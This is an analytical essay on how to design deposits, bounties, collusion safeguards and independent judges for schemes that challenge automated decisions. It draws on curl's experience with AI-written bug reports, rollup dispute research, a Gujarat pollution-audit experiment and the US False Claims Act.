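It is harder to decide what to do with reports that are accurate but don't qualify. If every OSS-Scanner report had carried a deposit, a strict rule that refunds only qualifying reports would have kept 40 of the 45 deposits, while a rule that refunds the deposit for any real problem would have kept only four. The second rule is fairer, and it wouldn't scare away a charity that finds a true error just outside the bounty's terms. But it wouldn't deter reports like the 36 about minor bugs, which take up much of the maintainers' time now. The agency could refund the deposits on such claims without paying a bounty, and publish examples of what it considers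 too minor so that people can judge before they file.

For people appealing their own refusals, a deposit works like the refundable appeal fee, which AI also weakens. At the $200 fee, a correctly refused applicant used to lose $30 on average by appealing. If an AI writes the letter and cuts the cost of appealing from $150 to $10, she gains $110 on average. Raising the fee to about $325 would restore the difference, but few people who have just lost a benefit could pay it. The agency would do better to keep appeal fees low and require deposits only from people who file bounty claims in bulk.

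### Requiring a demonstration

A scheme can refuse to read a report until the reporter has shown the error in a way that others can repeat. OpenAI, for example, requires a hijacking attack to work half the time. The judge has to run the demonstration, because the fake debugger output submitted to curl would have satisfied a rule that only required reporters to attach a demonstration.

If a computer can test submissions, bad ones take up almost none of the reviewers' time. curl puts proposed changes to its code through about 200 automated checks, and nobody spends time on a change until it passes. In January 2026, Stenberg said that low-quality AI submissions hadn't been a problem among these proposed changes, although the people submitting them had access to the same AI tools.

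A demonstration was once evidence of effort as well as accuracy, because a reporter had to understand a flaw to reproduce it. That kept careless people out. Stenberg says producing one now takes "just a prompt or two". The OSS-Scanner reports all came with code to run, but the maintainers confirmed only five. Running the code could show whether curl misbehaved, but people had to decide whether the misbehaviour could hurt anyone. Stenberg describes AI models generating combinations of settings that no real user would choose and labelling the result a vulnerability.

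Some challenges can meet such a rule, because software can re-run a disputed decision or score a better model submitted for a bounty. A payslip is close to a demonstration, but the judge can't test it by running software, and AI makes payslips easier to fake. The judge can ask the employer or the tax office to confirm the figure, which takes longer but needs no special skill.

### Reputation and limits on submissions

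Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript programs, received over 30 reports between 15 December and 15 January, more than its security team could handle. It then required reporters to have a score of at least 1.0 on Signal, HackerOne's measure of the quality of a person's past reports. People with no record could still send a limited number. On 19 February 2026, Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026) added that newcomers could no longer report through HackerOne and would have to contact the security team through a chat service.

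In any reputation system, a banned person can come back as a newcomer, and keeping newcomers out to prevent this also shuts out honest beginners. A good record doesn't guarantee a good report either. One of the early AI-written reports sent to curl described a flaw that didn't exist, and it came from a user with a decent reputation on HackerOne.

Bugcrowd reviews any account that sends ten invalid reports in a row and may suspend it for 30 days if the reports came from unchecked automation. After ten invalid reports, the account's owner must also prove their identity. A person whose reports are right 1% of the time has a 90% chance of getting the first ten all wrong. For the careful researcher, who is right 60% of the time, the chance is about one in 10,000. The rule separates the two well, but a careless person can send ten reports before anything happens and then ten more from a new account,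 which is why the identity check matters. According to a summary of Ford's *Continuing our work to reduce AI slop submissions and protect signal quality*, Bugcrowd later made identity checks compulsory for the bounties it manages and slowed submissions from accounts with poor records. Neither announcement gives figures on how well the limits worked.

The benefits agency could copy this for bounty claims, with a few free attempts for newcomers and a higher limit for charities whose claims are usually right. Appeals are different because most applicants have only one refusal to dispute and so have no track record. The agency already knows who they are, and a limit of one open appeal for each decision stops repeat filing without preventing anyone from appealing. A limit on the total number of appeals would penalise the people who took longest to find help.

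### Letting software sort the reports

AI that can write reports could also help to read them. HackerOne gives qualifying open-source projects free access to AI-assisted sorting, but it didn't say in its announcement how often the sorting is right.

Suppose the agency receives 1,000 bounty claims, 50 of them true, and a tool rejects 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. The judge then reads only 235 claims, and 19% of those are true instead of 5%, but nobody reads the five true claims the tool rejected. This may be acceptable for bounty claims if the claimant can insist on a human reader by putting up a deposit. In appeals, a person loses $3,000 for each true claim the tool rejects, so the tool should only set the order in which the judge reads the files.

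A tool may also do this poorly. Stenberg finds that AI models are still bad at telling a vulnerability from an ordinary bug, which is now the main question at curl, though he says human reporters are bad at it too. A tool similar to the one that wrote the report may also make the same mistake.

Finding duplicates is easier. People who run the same AI tools on the same code find the same flaws, sometimes several days in a row. Software can group their reports so that the maintainers assess each flaw only once. The agency could similarly group nearly identical appeals and settle them with one ruling, as in a collective appeal, though every file would still need a new calculation.

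### Taking away the reward

Without a cash reward, people report flaws only if they get something else in return, such as public credit. In the earlier example, the careless reporter will still send her $1 report if she values credit for a confirmed flaw at more than $100. The careful researcher, who spends $400 for a 60% chance of a confirmed flaw, must value that credit at more than $667. Unlike a deposit, removing the reward can therefore drive away the careful researcher and keep the careless one.

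This didn't happen at curl, or at least not visibly. The project expected to publish its thirtieth vulnerability of 2026 before the middle of the year, compared with 87 it had paid for in almost seven years. AI had probably made careful work much cheaper. If the researcher's cost drops from $400 to $20, credit worth $33 is enough. curl is also famous among security researchers, and finding a flaw in it helps a career.

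The curl case is weak support for unpaid schemes elsewhere. Hardly anyone builds a career on finding errors in benefit refusals, so an agency that dropped its bounty would probably lose the charities and researchers who need the money to pay staff. It would still receive all the appeals, because applicants appeal to get the benefit.

### Claims with no quick test

Many claims about decisions can't be tested by a computer. If a charity lists 40 refusals of people with irregular pay and says the agency got them wrong, somebody has to read the files. The judge can start by reading five of the 40, chosen at random, and continue only if at least three are wrong. If 32 of the 40 really are wrong, the list passes 95% of the time. If the charity has copied out a list without checking it and only four are wrong, about the usual rate, it passes 0.4% of the time. The judge can therefore reject nearly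 all such lists after reading five files instead of 40.

The sample works because the judge can recognise an error once she has read the file. It helps much less in disputes over whether an applicant made "reasonable efforts" to find work, since a second judge might reach a different count from the same five files. For these claims, the agency can require the challenger to name the fact or rule that the refusal got wrong, and the judge can return any letter that names neither and ask the challenger to add one. This filter is mild, and an AI can pass it by inventing a fact. The judge still has to read the letters that pass, so the agency has to budget for the reading before it opens the scheme.

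## Preventing collusion and keeping the judge independent

A deposit deters an operator only if the operator really loses it, and a bounty helps only if the person who claims it didn't help to create the error. Secret arrangements can defeat both:

- The operator challenges its own wrong decision through a second identity and wins back its deposit.
- The operator pays a challenger who has found an error to keep quiet.
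- An employee plants an error, tells a friend where it is and takes a share of the bounty.

The judge can also be part of the arrangement, or can depend so heavily on one side that no arrangement is necessary.

### An operator that challenges itself

Lee (2025), in *Hollow Victory*, studied self-challenges on optimistic rollups, where several people can dispute the same result at once and the first to win takes the reward. When an honest challenger opens a dispute, the operator can open another from an account it controls. Because the operator is a party to both disputes, it can quickly lose the one against its own account, which collects the reward, and finish the honest challenger's dispute later. If the winner receives a share *α* of the deposit *D*, the operator loses only (1 − *α*) × *D*.

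Suppose the benefits agency deposits $60,000 on each refusal, enough to deter cheating when outsiders check 5% of its decisions. The scheme pays 95% of a forfeited deposit to the winning challenger. If the winner is a contractor secretly working for the agency, an honest challenger gets nothing for her work, and the agency loses only $3,000 instead of $60,000. With a 5% chance of detection, a wrong refusal then costs the agency an average of $150 in lost deposits but saves it $3,000.

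Most rollups pay the winner all or nearly all of the deposit, according to Lee. Arbitrum guarantees only 1%, although its governing body can award more. A low guaranteed reward makes self-challenges expensive, but it also gives honest people little reason to check.

An operator without a second identity can sell the victory instead. In Lee's analysis, it auctions a guarantee that the winning bidder's dispute will finish first, and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. Suppose there are *n* bidders and the prize is worth slightly different amounts to each, spread evenly over a range of width *μ*. The operator's average loss is then

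(1 − *α*) × *D* + 2*μ* / (*n* + 1)

If the range is $3,000, the agency loses $5,000 on average with two bidders and $4,000 with five. Competition among challengers therefore helps the operator. Lee probably overestimates how many people would bid, because he compares the cost of bidding with the winner's average profit. With five bidders that profit is $500, but each bidder has only a one-in-five chance of earning it. Even so, two bidders are enough to return most of the deposit.

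Lee proposes holding the reward until every dispute about the same result is over, then paying it by a fixed rule, such as the order in which challengers filed, so that the operator gains nothing by quickly losing a dispute to a friend. But anyone who sees an honest challenge arrive could immediately file a copy. To prevent this, challengers can file a fingerprint of their claim and reveal the claim only after a deadline. Filing a fingerprint may still alert others that someone has found an error, so Lee suggests considering regular filings as a test of whether people are checking.

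The agency could do the same with sealed envelopes. Every registered checker would send one to the ombudsman each Friday, containing either a claim or a blank sheet, and the ombudsman would open them all together. Checkers couldn't be allowed to withdraw an envelope, because the agency's friend could then file a claim about every wrong refusal and withdraw the claims about errors nobody else had found.

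### The price of silence

A bribe has to be worth more to the challenger than the reward for reporting. Apel, Avarikioti and colleagues (2025), in *Calyx*, work out how large the reward must be to make bribery unprofitable. Let *S* be the deposit that a successful challenger receives, *c* the cost of proving the error, *G* the operator's gain from cheating and *N* the number of people able to report it. Each of them gives up *S* − *c* by staying silent, and the operator has to pay them all because any one of them could expose it. Bribery therefore doesn't pay if

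*S* − *c* > *G* / *N*

With only one possible challenger, the reward has to exceed the operator's entire gain plus the cost of proof. Suppose the agency knowingly leaves the back-pay fault in place. The fault saves it $2.4 million on 800 wrong refusals, and proving the pattern costs $1,000. The reward has to be more than $2,401,000 if only one researcher can find the fault, and more than $121,000 if 20 can. For a single $3,000 refusal that costs $100 to prove, the reward has to be more than $3,100 with one possible challenger and $250 with 20.

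Protection against collusion depends on how many independent people could report the error. If one foundation funds all 20 researchers, the agency may need to persuade only the foundation. Apel and colleagues also leave out money from outside the system. An agency that feared a scandal might pay far more than the $2.4 million it saved.

A cheating operator can use a program on the blockchain to pay bribes automatically, so nobody has to trust its promise. A benefits agency would find it harder to make such a promise enforceable, but it could write a settlement with a confidentiality clause. It might pay the cleaner her $3,000 and another $2,000 if she never mentions how the agency treats back pay. The scheme should therefore forbid private payments to challengers and require the judge to rule on every challenge filed, even if the challenger later withdraws it.

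### Errors planted for the bounty

An employee who can change the agency's software can create an error that qualifies for a bounty. If a friend reports the pattern of errors and they split the agency's $5,000 payment, each earns $2,500 while applicants lose benefits. No test for false claims would catch this, because the error is real.

If the agency's tamper-evident log also records who changed the software and when, the judge can look up when an error entered the system before paying. A report filed a few days after the change that introduced the error deserves a closer look than one about a fault that has been there for years. The agency can also require two people to approve each change and bar its staff, contractors and their families from claiming bounties.

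An employee might sell the list of errors that the auditor planted to test checkers. With 30 planted errors and a $500 reward for each, the list is worth up to $15,000. If good checkers usually find 80% of planted errors, a good checker has about a 0.12% chance of finding all 30, so a perfect score is a reason to investigate. The auditor should also keep the list from agency staff.

Competition authorities break up secret agreements by rewarding the first member to confess. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the example of a truck makers' cartel that the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN, which had revealed the cartel, received full immunity and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion.

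The agency could promise immunity and $5,000 to the employee or the friend, whichever reports the other first. Each would then earn more by confessing than the $2,500 they would get by sharing the bounty. The penalty for the other person has to be larger than the reward, or the pair could plant an error, have one of them confess, and split the profit.

### Paying every valid challenger

Paying only one winner makes it valuable to control who comes first. Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, asked whether a scheme can meet two goals at once when some challengers secretly work with the operator:

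- If the operator has cheated, no honest challenger should expect to lose money by challenging.
- If a challenger exposes the cheating, the operator and its secret partners should together lose at least a fixed share of the deposit.

They examined three ways of deciding who comes first. Suppose the reward is $50,000, each of 20 challengers has to spend $800 to find the error, and the winner has to spend another $200 to pursue the dispute.

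If the operator sells first place, one of its partners can always outbid the honest challengers, because the payment stays within the coalition. Every honest challenger then loses $800, and no reward is large enough to prevent this. A benefits agency that opens its own post can similarly favor a friend by stamping their letter with the earliest date.

If an outsider sells first place, as the companies that decide the order of transactions on a blockchain can, challengers bid against one another for it. First place is worth $49,800 to someone who has already found the error, so competition pushes the price close to that. The winner has almost nothing left to cover the $800 she spent earlier. A larger reward doesn't help, because the bids rise with it.

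A fair draw among challenges that arrive at about the same time works better. Each challenger has one chance in 20 of winning, so she needs a reward of at least 20 × $800 + $200, or $16,200, to break even. Paying one winner can work under this rule, but the necessary reward grows with the number of challengers.

Lee and colleagues propose paying every valid challenger an equal amount and destroying the rest of the deposit, so that being first has almost no value. Let *N* be the number of challengers, *φ* the share of them who collude, *c* the highest cost any challenger faces, *D* the deposit, *α* the share of it that the scheme pays out and *η* the share that the coalition has to lose.

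Each challenger receives *αD*/*N*, which has to be at least *c*. The coalition loses *D* and gets back *φαD*, so its loss is (1 − *φα*) × *D*, which has to be at least *ηD*. Together these conditions give

*Nc* / *D* ≤ *α* ≤ (1 − *η*) / *φ*

and *α* can't be more than 100%.

Suppose eight of the 20 challengers collude, each challenge costs $1,000, the deposit is $100,000 and the coalition has to lose at least 70% of it. The scheme must pay out at least 20% of the deposit to cover the challengers' total costs of $20,000. It can pay out at most 75% (0.3 / 0.4), because the colluders receive 40% of the payout and the coalition can recover no more than 30% of the deposit. If the scheme pays out half the deposit, each challenger receives $2,500 and each honest one gains $1,500. The eight colluders recover $20,000, so the coalition loses $80,000.

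| Share paid out | Gain for each honest challenger | Coalition's loss | Cost of silencing all 12 honest challengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $0 | $92,000 | About $15,000 |
| 50% | $1,500 | $80,000 | About $55,000 |
| 75% | $2,750 | $70,000 | $88,000 |

The last column combines this design with the reasoning about bribes. Suppose 11 honest challengers have accepted a bribe and the twelfth is deciding whether to report. If she does, the eight colluders will also file valid challenges to recover part of the deposit. She then receives a ninth of the $50,000 paid out, which is half the deposit, and gains about $4,556 after her costs. Twelve bribes of that size cost about $55,000. If nobody could join her, she would gain $49,000, and bribing all 12 would cost $588,000.

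Paying everyone therefore protects the scheme against self-challenges but makes it cheaper to bribe people to stay silent. An agency should choose a share near the top of the permitted range if it is more worried about bribery, and near the bottom if it is more worried about self-challenges.

Lee and colleagues also say that their design avoids the fair draw's problem with large numbers of challengers. They prove that honest challengers can join without the operator needing a larger deposit, but only while colluders make up more than 1 − *η* of all challengers (30% in the example). If the number of colluders stays at eight, their share falls below 30% once there are 27 challengers in total, and the deposit then has to be at least $1,000 per challenger.

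If 40% of challengers always collude, a $100,000 deposit supports up to 75 challengers when the scheme pays everyone and up to 93 with a fair draw, because only the winner of a draw has to pursue the dispute. However, paying everyone prevents anyone from profiting by controlling the order and makes the coalition's loss more predictable. If the scheme pays out half the deposit, the coalition loses $80,000 on average either way, but in a draw it has a 40% chance of winning and losing only $50,000.

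### Assumptions that an open scheme may break

Lee and colleagues assume that fewer than half of the challengers collude, which is hard to ensure if anyone can file under several names. Suppose the agency adds 180 false identities to its eight partners, so that together with the 12 honest challengers there are 200. If the scheme still pays out half the deposit, each challenger receives $250. The honest ones lose $750 each, and the coalition recovers $47,000. Whoever runs the scheme therefore has to check identities and look for challengers who share an address, employer or bank account.

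The designer also has to know the highest cost any challenger could face. If finding the back-pay pattern took 200 hours at $40 an hour, it would cost $8,000 instead of $1,000. Twenty such challengers would need $160,000 in total, which is more than the $100,000 deposit. The scheme could refund each person's actual costs instead, but then it would need to stop people from inflating them.

Preventing collusion and keeping the judge independent both concern cases where the operator has cheated, so neither solves the verifier's dilemma. If one result in ten is wrong, a challenger spends $7,200 checking the nine correct results for every $1,500 she gains from the wrong one.

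Equal payment also attracts people who copy, because someone who waits for a pattern to become known and files the same evidence gets as much as the person who found it. Lee and colleagues mention paying early challengers more, but a cheating operator knows about its own error before anyone else and can prepare a partner to file early. Sealed filing reduces copying without rewarding speed.

The model covers a single round in which the scheme can process every valid challenge and an honest challenge always succeeds. Real disputes can take many rounds, and a judge with limited time may have to turn some challengers away, which gives challengers a reason to file early again. The judge may also be wrong or dishonest.

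Destroying money is simple on a blockchain but strange for a public agency. The agency could instead pay the remainder into a fund it can't draw on, because it loses nothing if the money returns to its budget the following year.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A judge who depends on the operator for work can favour the operator without a secret agreement. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of removing that dependence. Certain factories there must submit a yearly pollution audit, and each normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories that disclosed a payment paid about $510 on average, while a thorough audit cost about $430 to $850, with textile plants at the upper end. Most of the factories processed textiles, so at these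 prices many auditors had probably not taken all the required measurements.

The researchers studied 473 factories in 2009 and 2010 and randomly chose 233 of them for a different system:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid each auditor about $960 per factory in the first year, whatever the result.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the audit visits, usually within about a week.
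- In the second year, auditors earned between about $745 and $1,120, depending on how accurate their reports were.

Under the ordinary system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the legal limit, compared with 19% when independent staff measured the same factories. Under the new system, the figures were 39% and 14%. The gap therefore fell from 54 percentage points to 25, although the researchers' text gives the first figure as 60. The gap also shrank for the other pollutants, but it didn't disappear, so even auditors with good incentives reported some factories as cleaner than they were.

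About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system also had lower concentrations of pollution than the others. Duflo and colleagues expected this because the regulator could fine or close a factory, and honest reports would make those penalties more likely. A benefits agency that can ignore its judge has no similar reason to improve.

The random assignment of factories lets the researchers attribute the results to the package as a whole, but not to any one part, because the auditors' independence, higher pay and re-checks began together. Accuracy pay began a year later, after the auditors had already worked under re-checks for a year, so comparing the two years can't isolate its effect. The auditors had also volunteered for the new system, and volunteers may have been more willing to report honestly.

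Another part of the experiment tested more frequent government inspections on their own. Inspectors increased their visits from about two to four a year and reported more violations, but pollution didn't fall significantly in a preliminary analysis. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

The safest option for the benefits agency is to copy all the safeguards together. An outside body would assign judges at random and pay them a fixed fee that covers the time needed to read a file. A second judge would rehear some cases, and accurate judges would earn more. Letting challengers choose the judge, as users of Europe's dispute bodies do, would bias judges toward challengers instead of the agency.

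### When money decides the vote

Some blockchain services let people who hold a digital token act as the judge. Polymarket, a website for betting on future events, sends disputed outcomes to the holders of a token called UMA. Each holder's vote counts in proportion to the tokens they have committed, and those who vote with the minority lose a small part of their committed tokens.

In March 2025, these voters ruled on a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. People had traded about $7 million on it. The voters chose "yes", although the two governments hadn't signed a deal. Users accused one large holder of casting about five million tokens through three accounts, roughly a quarter of the votes. Polymarket acknowledged that the ruling went against its own clarification of the rules, but refused to give refunds.

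People still dispute whether anyone bought the result. Another explanation at the time was that the large holders had no bets on the market and voted for the answer they expected to win, to collect their reward and avoid a penalty. Either explanation is bad for the system. A quarter of the votes can decide a case if other voters want to be on the winning side.

Buying votes may also cost less than the price of the tokens, because a buyer can vote and then sell them, losing only any fall in their price plus any penalty. In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a bribe that can cost nothing. Suppose voters earn $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $11 to anyone who votes for the wrong answer and loses. Someone who votes for the wrong answer gets $10 if it wins and $11 if it loses, while someone who votes for the right answer gets at most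 $10. Since everyone has a reason to vote for the wrong answer, it wins and the briber pays nobody.

Paying voters for agreeing with each other leaves a scheme open to collusion. In Gujarat, auditors' pay depended on an independent measurement instead. A scheme for automated decisions can similarly mix in disputes whose answers an auditor already knows and pay judges according to how many of those they get right. It should also exclude anyone with a stake in the result from judging and give each judge one vote.

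### Committees with deposits

Alves and colleagues also give votes in proportion to money in their system for re-running AI models, but their committee only has to check whether two outputs are identical. They assume that holders of at least two thirds of the money at stake are honest. If a dishonest group took control, the remaining holders could create a separate version of the network that penalises the group. A benefits agency has no similar last resort, except perhaps a court.

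Because two thirds of the committee have to confirm an output, slightly more than a third can convict an honest operator. Verifiers then receive part of the operator's forfeited deposit, which gives them a reason to convict wrongly. A judge should earn the same fee whichever side wins.

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee for work that involves more judgement. Its members decide whether "skills", packages of instructions and software that people can add to an AI system, are safe. Auditors with better records have more influence, and all auditors lose money if they vote against the final result or if a later review overturns their decision. In tests on 1,079 skills, the committee was right 97.6% of the time, and its accuracy stayed stable when 20–40% of auditors colluded. The system assumes that honest auditors hold a majority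 of the vote after weighting by reputation, and the tests don't cover cases where that assumption fails.

Its public record includes each auditor's identity and vote. This makes careless auditors easier to identify, but it also lets a briber confirm that an auditor voted as agreed. Idowu and colleagues describe a similar conflict in markets, where published prices help expose corruption but also help cartel members monitor one another. The benefits agency's panel could publish its reasons and the overall vote, and show individual votes only to the person who audits the judges.

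### Choosing the judge

| Judge | Cost and speed | Expertise | Exposure to pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator's own staff | Cheap and fast | Know the rules and the files | High: the operator controls their pay and careers |
| Paid outside panel | Moderate | The scheme can recruit specialists | Depends on who appoints and pays the members |
| Jury drawn at random | Moderate to high, because each jury needs instruction | Little technical knowledge, but varied experience of ordinary life | Low before the draw; higher if people can identify and contact jurors |
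| Court | Expensive and slow | Strong on law, often weaker on software | Usually low, though the richer side can afford better lawyers |

A member of staff can decide the cleaner's case by comparing two payslips with an income figure, and waiting months for a court would do her more harm than a small risk of bias. Staff are a poor choice to judge the claim that the agency's system misreads back pay in general, because a ruling against the agency could cost it $2.4 million and embarrass the reviewer's manager. An outside panel with a statistician and a benefits lawyer would be better for that claim.

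Panels can lose their independence gradually. Idowu and colleagues cite research on regulators who adopt an industry's way of thinking after years of contact with it, and say that agencies often rotate staff to prevent this. They also note that collusion is easier when a small group meets repeatedly. The agency could appoint 30 panel members for fixed terms and draw three at random for each case. The rules should also prevent the agency from dismissing a member because of a ruling.

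Drawing panels at random works only if most of the pool is honest. If 10% of the members would take a bribe, they would form a majority on about 2.8% of three-person panels and 0.09% of nine-person panels drawn from a large pool. If 40% would take one, the figures are 35% and 27%. A larger panel therefore helps much more when few members are corrupt than when many are.

Juries may be most useful where the law relies on ordinary judgement. For example, people without legal training can have a sensible opinion on whether an applicant made "reasonable efforts" to find work. But a jury's answer could vary with who is on it, and a jury would have trouble with a dispute about rounding errors in a neural network.

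Courts are best kept for disputes about the law, serious claims of corruption and appeals against the panel's rulings. They can order an agency to act, while a panel's ruling may need separate legislation to be binding. Very few people would sue over a $3,000 benefit, so a scheme that relied only on courts would leave most errors uncorrected.

The agency can combine these judges to save money. Suppose a staff reviewer costs $20 per file, a panel costs $200 per file and 2,000 people appeal. Sending every appeal to the panel would cost $400,000. If staff decide all the appeals and the panel rehears a random fifth of them, the total is $120,000. If a reviewer wrongly upholds ten refusals to please the agency, there is an 89% chance that the panel will rehear at least one of them. The panel has to draw the sample itself, because otherwise the agency could leave out those ten.

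## Funding rewards and making the operator correct errors

After an independent judge confirms that the benefits agency made an error, someone still has to pay the person who proved it, and the agency has to correct it. These problems are connected because who funds the reward affects whether the agency would rather admit an error or fight the claim.

### Three sources of money

The operator can pay rewards from its own budget, a legislature can pay them from public funds, or a law can give challengers a share of the penalties that operators pay.

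| Source | Effect on people looking for errors | Effect on the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's budget | The operator can cut rewards or narrow the rules when findings become expensive | Each confirmed error costs it a reward as well as a repayment |
| Public funds | Rewards can continue when errors are rare, if the legislature keeps paying | The reward costs it nothing, but the repayment still does |
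| Share of penalties | Rewards grow with the harm, but there is no reward without a penalty | Losing costs more, so it takes more care but may also fight harder |

The reward is usually a small part of what the agency must pay if it admits an error. If it admits that it misreads back pay, it owes $2.4 million to 800 people and perhaps $5,000 to the researcher who found the pattern. Paying the $5,000 from a public fund hardly changes the agency's motive to deny the error. A public fund still helps because the agency can't close it after an embarrassing finding.

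A penalty can change the motive, depending on when the agency has to pay it. Suppose contesting the claim would cost the agency $300,000, and it would lose 60% of the time.

| Penalty | Cost of admitting | Average cost of contesting |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.4 million | $1.74 million |
| $2.4 million, whether it admits or loses | $4.8 million | $3.18 million |
| $2.4 million, only if it contests and loses | $2.4 million | $3.18 million |

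Admitting the error early saves the agency money only if it spares the agency the penalty. But if the researcher's reward is a share of that penalty, an early admission leaves her with nothing. A scheme that forgives the penalty therefore has to pay her from a public fund or give her a share of the whole recovery.

Penalties work less well on public bodies than on companies. A fine on a benefits agency moves public money from one account to another, and the agency might cover it by cutting telephone staff.

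### Paying enforcers by results

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) proposes ways to stop enforcers from taking bribes. One is to let anyone enforce the law and keep the fine that a convicted offender pays. An enforcer who lost a case would have to pay the other side's legal expenses, which discourages weak cases. If the fine is $60,000, an enforcer who can collect all of it won't accept a smaller bribe, and the offender has no reason to offer a larger one.

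Landes and Posner (1975), in *The Private Enforcement of Law*, replied that private enforcement is clearly better in a narrower area than Becker and Stigler believed. Their main concern was that it can cause too much enforcement. A government can deter an offence cheaply by catching few offenders and fining them heavily. If a wrong refusal saves the agency $3,000 and checkers catch 5% of them, a $60,000 fine costs the agency an average of $3,000 per wrong refusal. But if checkers keep the fine, such a large reward attracts many more of them. Once they catch half of the wrong refusals, the average penalty is $30,000, ten times what the agency saved, and society is paying for ten times as much successful detection.

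Lowering the fine would reduce the rush, but it would also reduce the punishment. When the checker keeps the whole fine, the same sum has to deter the operator and pay for the right amount of checking, and no single sum is guaranteed to do both. Paying checkers only a share of the fine lets the designer set the fine and the reward separately.

Private enforcers also have less reason to overlook harmless breaches. If the law requires a refusal letter within ten days, a public inspector can ignore one that arrives on the eleventh, but someone who earns $500 for each late letter has a reason to pursue it.

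Paying by results can also produce too little enforcement. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* develops the economist Mitchell Polinsky's 1980 argument that enforcers who earn money from each detection may hold back because strong deterrence reduces their revenue. The benefits agency would have this problem if it gave one charity the exclusive right to check refusals of people with irregular pay. At $500 for each wrong refusal, the charity could earn up to $400,000 a year while the back-pay fault remained, but reporting the fault would earn it a single payment of $5,000.

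The agency can reduce this temptation by letting several charities compete and by paying much more for finding the cause of a group of errors than for reporting another example. It still has to pay for examples, since a researcher may need many to find the cause.

### The False Claims Act

In the United States, the False Claims Act lets private people sue companies that knowingly defraud the federal government. A company that loses pays three times the damage plus penalties. The person who sued, called a "relator", typically receives 15–30% of the money recovered, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*.

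The relator files the suit in secret and gives a copy only to the government. The government has 60 days, which a court can extend, to investigate and decide whether to take over the case. If it declines, the relator can continue alone.

In the year to September 2025, relators filed a record 1,297 suits, up from 980 the year before. Settlements and judgments under the Act also reached a record of more than $6.8 billion, including over $5.3 billion from relators' suits. About $2.29 billion of that $5.3 billion came from suits the government had declined to join, according to *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* by the TAF Coalition, which campaigns for whistleblowers.

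The TAF Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) points out that these totals include a $1.6 billion verdict against the drug company Janssen, which had appealed and not yet paid. The government had declined to join that suit, so the verdict counts toward the $2.29 billion and makes up about 70% of it.

Relators sometimes win cases that the government declined. Ronald Streck accused the drug company Eli Lilly of misreporting its prices and so underpaying rebates to Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. The Justice Department declined the case, but Streck won before a jury. In May 2026 the Supreme Court refused to hear Lilly's appeal, which left a judgment of about $220 million in place, according to Baker Donelson's *Biding Time* (2026).

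In both the Lilly case and the back-pay fault, a wrong figure feeds into many payments, but Streck had to prove more than that the figure was wrong. As Bloomberg Law's *High Court Rejects Eli Lilly’s Challenge to $193 Million Award* (2026) explains, Lilly argued that it had tried in good faith to follow confusing rules. The appeals court rejected this because the jury could infer that Lilly knew of, or disregarded, an unjustifiable risk of breaking the law, a test that an honest programming mistake wouldn't meet.

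The best evidence that such suits prevent later fraud comes from *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?* by the economist Jetson Leder-Luis. He compared Medicare spending after several successful suits with what it would probably have been without them. He estimated that $1.9 billion in settlements saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by deterring further overbilling. Because he chose successful suits, the tenfold return can't be applied to the average suit, let alone a weak one.

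### Weak claims, waiting and government control

The government can end a relator's suit even after declining to join it. In *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C* (Willett, 2026), a federal appeals court upheld such a dismissal. Brook Jackson had worked for about two weeks at a company running trial sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. She reported her concerns to the drug regulator, and the company fired her the same day. Her suit claimed that Pfizer had given the regulator fabricated or manipulated data. The government first left her to pursue the case alone, then stepped in to end it, arguing that the claims lacked merit, conflicted with public-health policy and would burden several agencies with document requests.

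On 1 December 2026 another appeals court approved the dismissal, also at the government's request, of a suit that accused defence contractors of overcharging for military spare parts (Briseño, 2026, *4th Circ. Backs DOJ Move To End Defense Parts FCA Suit*).

The government's power to dismiss a claim protects companies and courts from weak claims. It makes sense when the government is the victim, because the claim belongs to the government. In a challenge against a benefits agency, however, the government is the accused. An agency with the same power could dismiss a claim about back pay because it conflicted with agency policy. The power to end a challenge therefore has to belong to the judge.

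Paying researchers a share of the recovered money can also reward delay. The back-pay fault withholds about $200,000 a month from applicants, so a researcher who expects 20% of the total gains another $40,000 for each month she delays reporting it. The False Claims Act makes waiting risky by barring a second private suit based on the same facts, so a person who waits may get nothing if someone else files first. The Act also lets a court reduce the share of a relator (the private person who brings the suit) who planned the fraud, and a relator convicted for a part in it gets nothing. If a relator pursues the case without the government and the claim was clearly frivolous, a court can make the relator pay the defendant's legal costs.

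A benefits agency could copy these rules and also stop counting losses three months after the fault could first have been discovered, so that nobody earns more by waiting longer.

The Act itself wouldn't help the cleaner, because it recovers money that others took from the government, and she is trying to recover money the government kept from her. It might apply if a contractor lied about the accuracy of the software it sold to the agency, but the government would still be the victim and would get most of the money.

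### The constitutional challenge to private suits

Companies facing these suits argue that only officials answerable to the president may enforce federal law. In 2024 a trial judge in Florida accepted part of this argument and ruled that relators are improperly appointed officers. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA's Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) explains that a relator doesn't hold a continuing office because the role is personal, ends with the case and earns at most a single payment.

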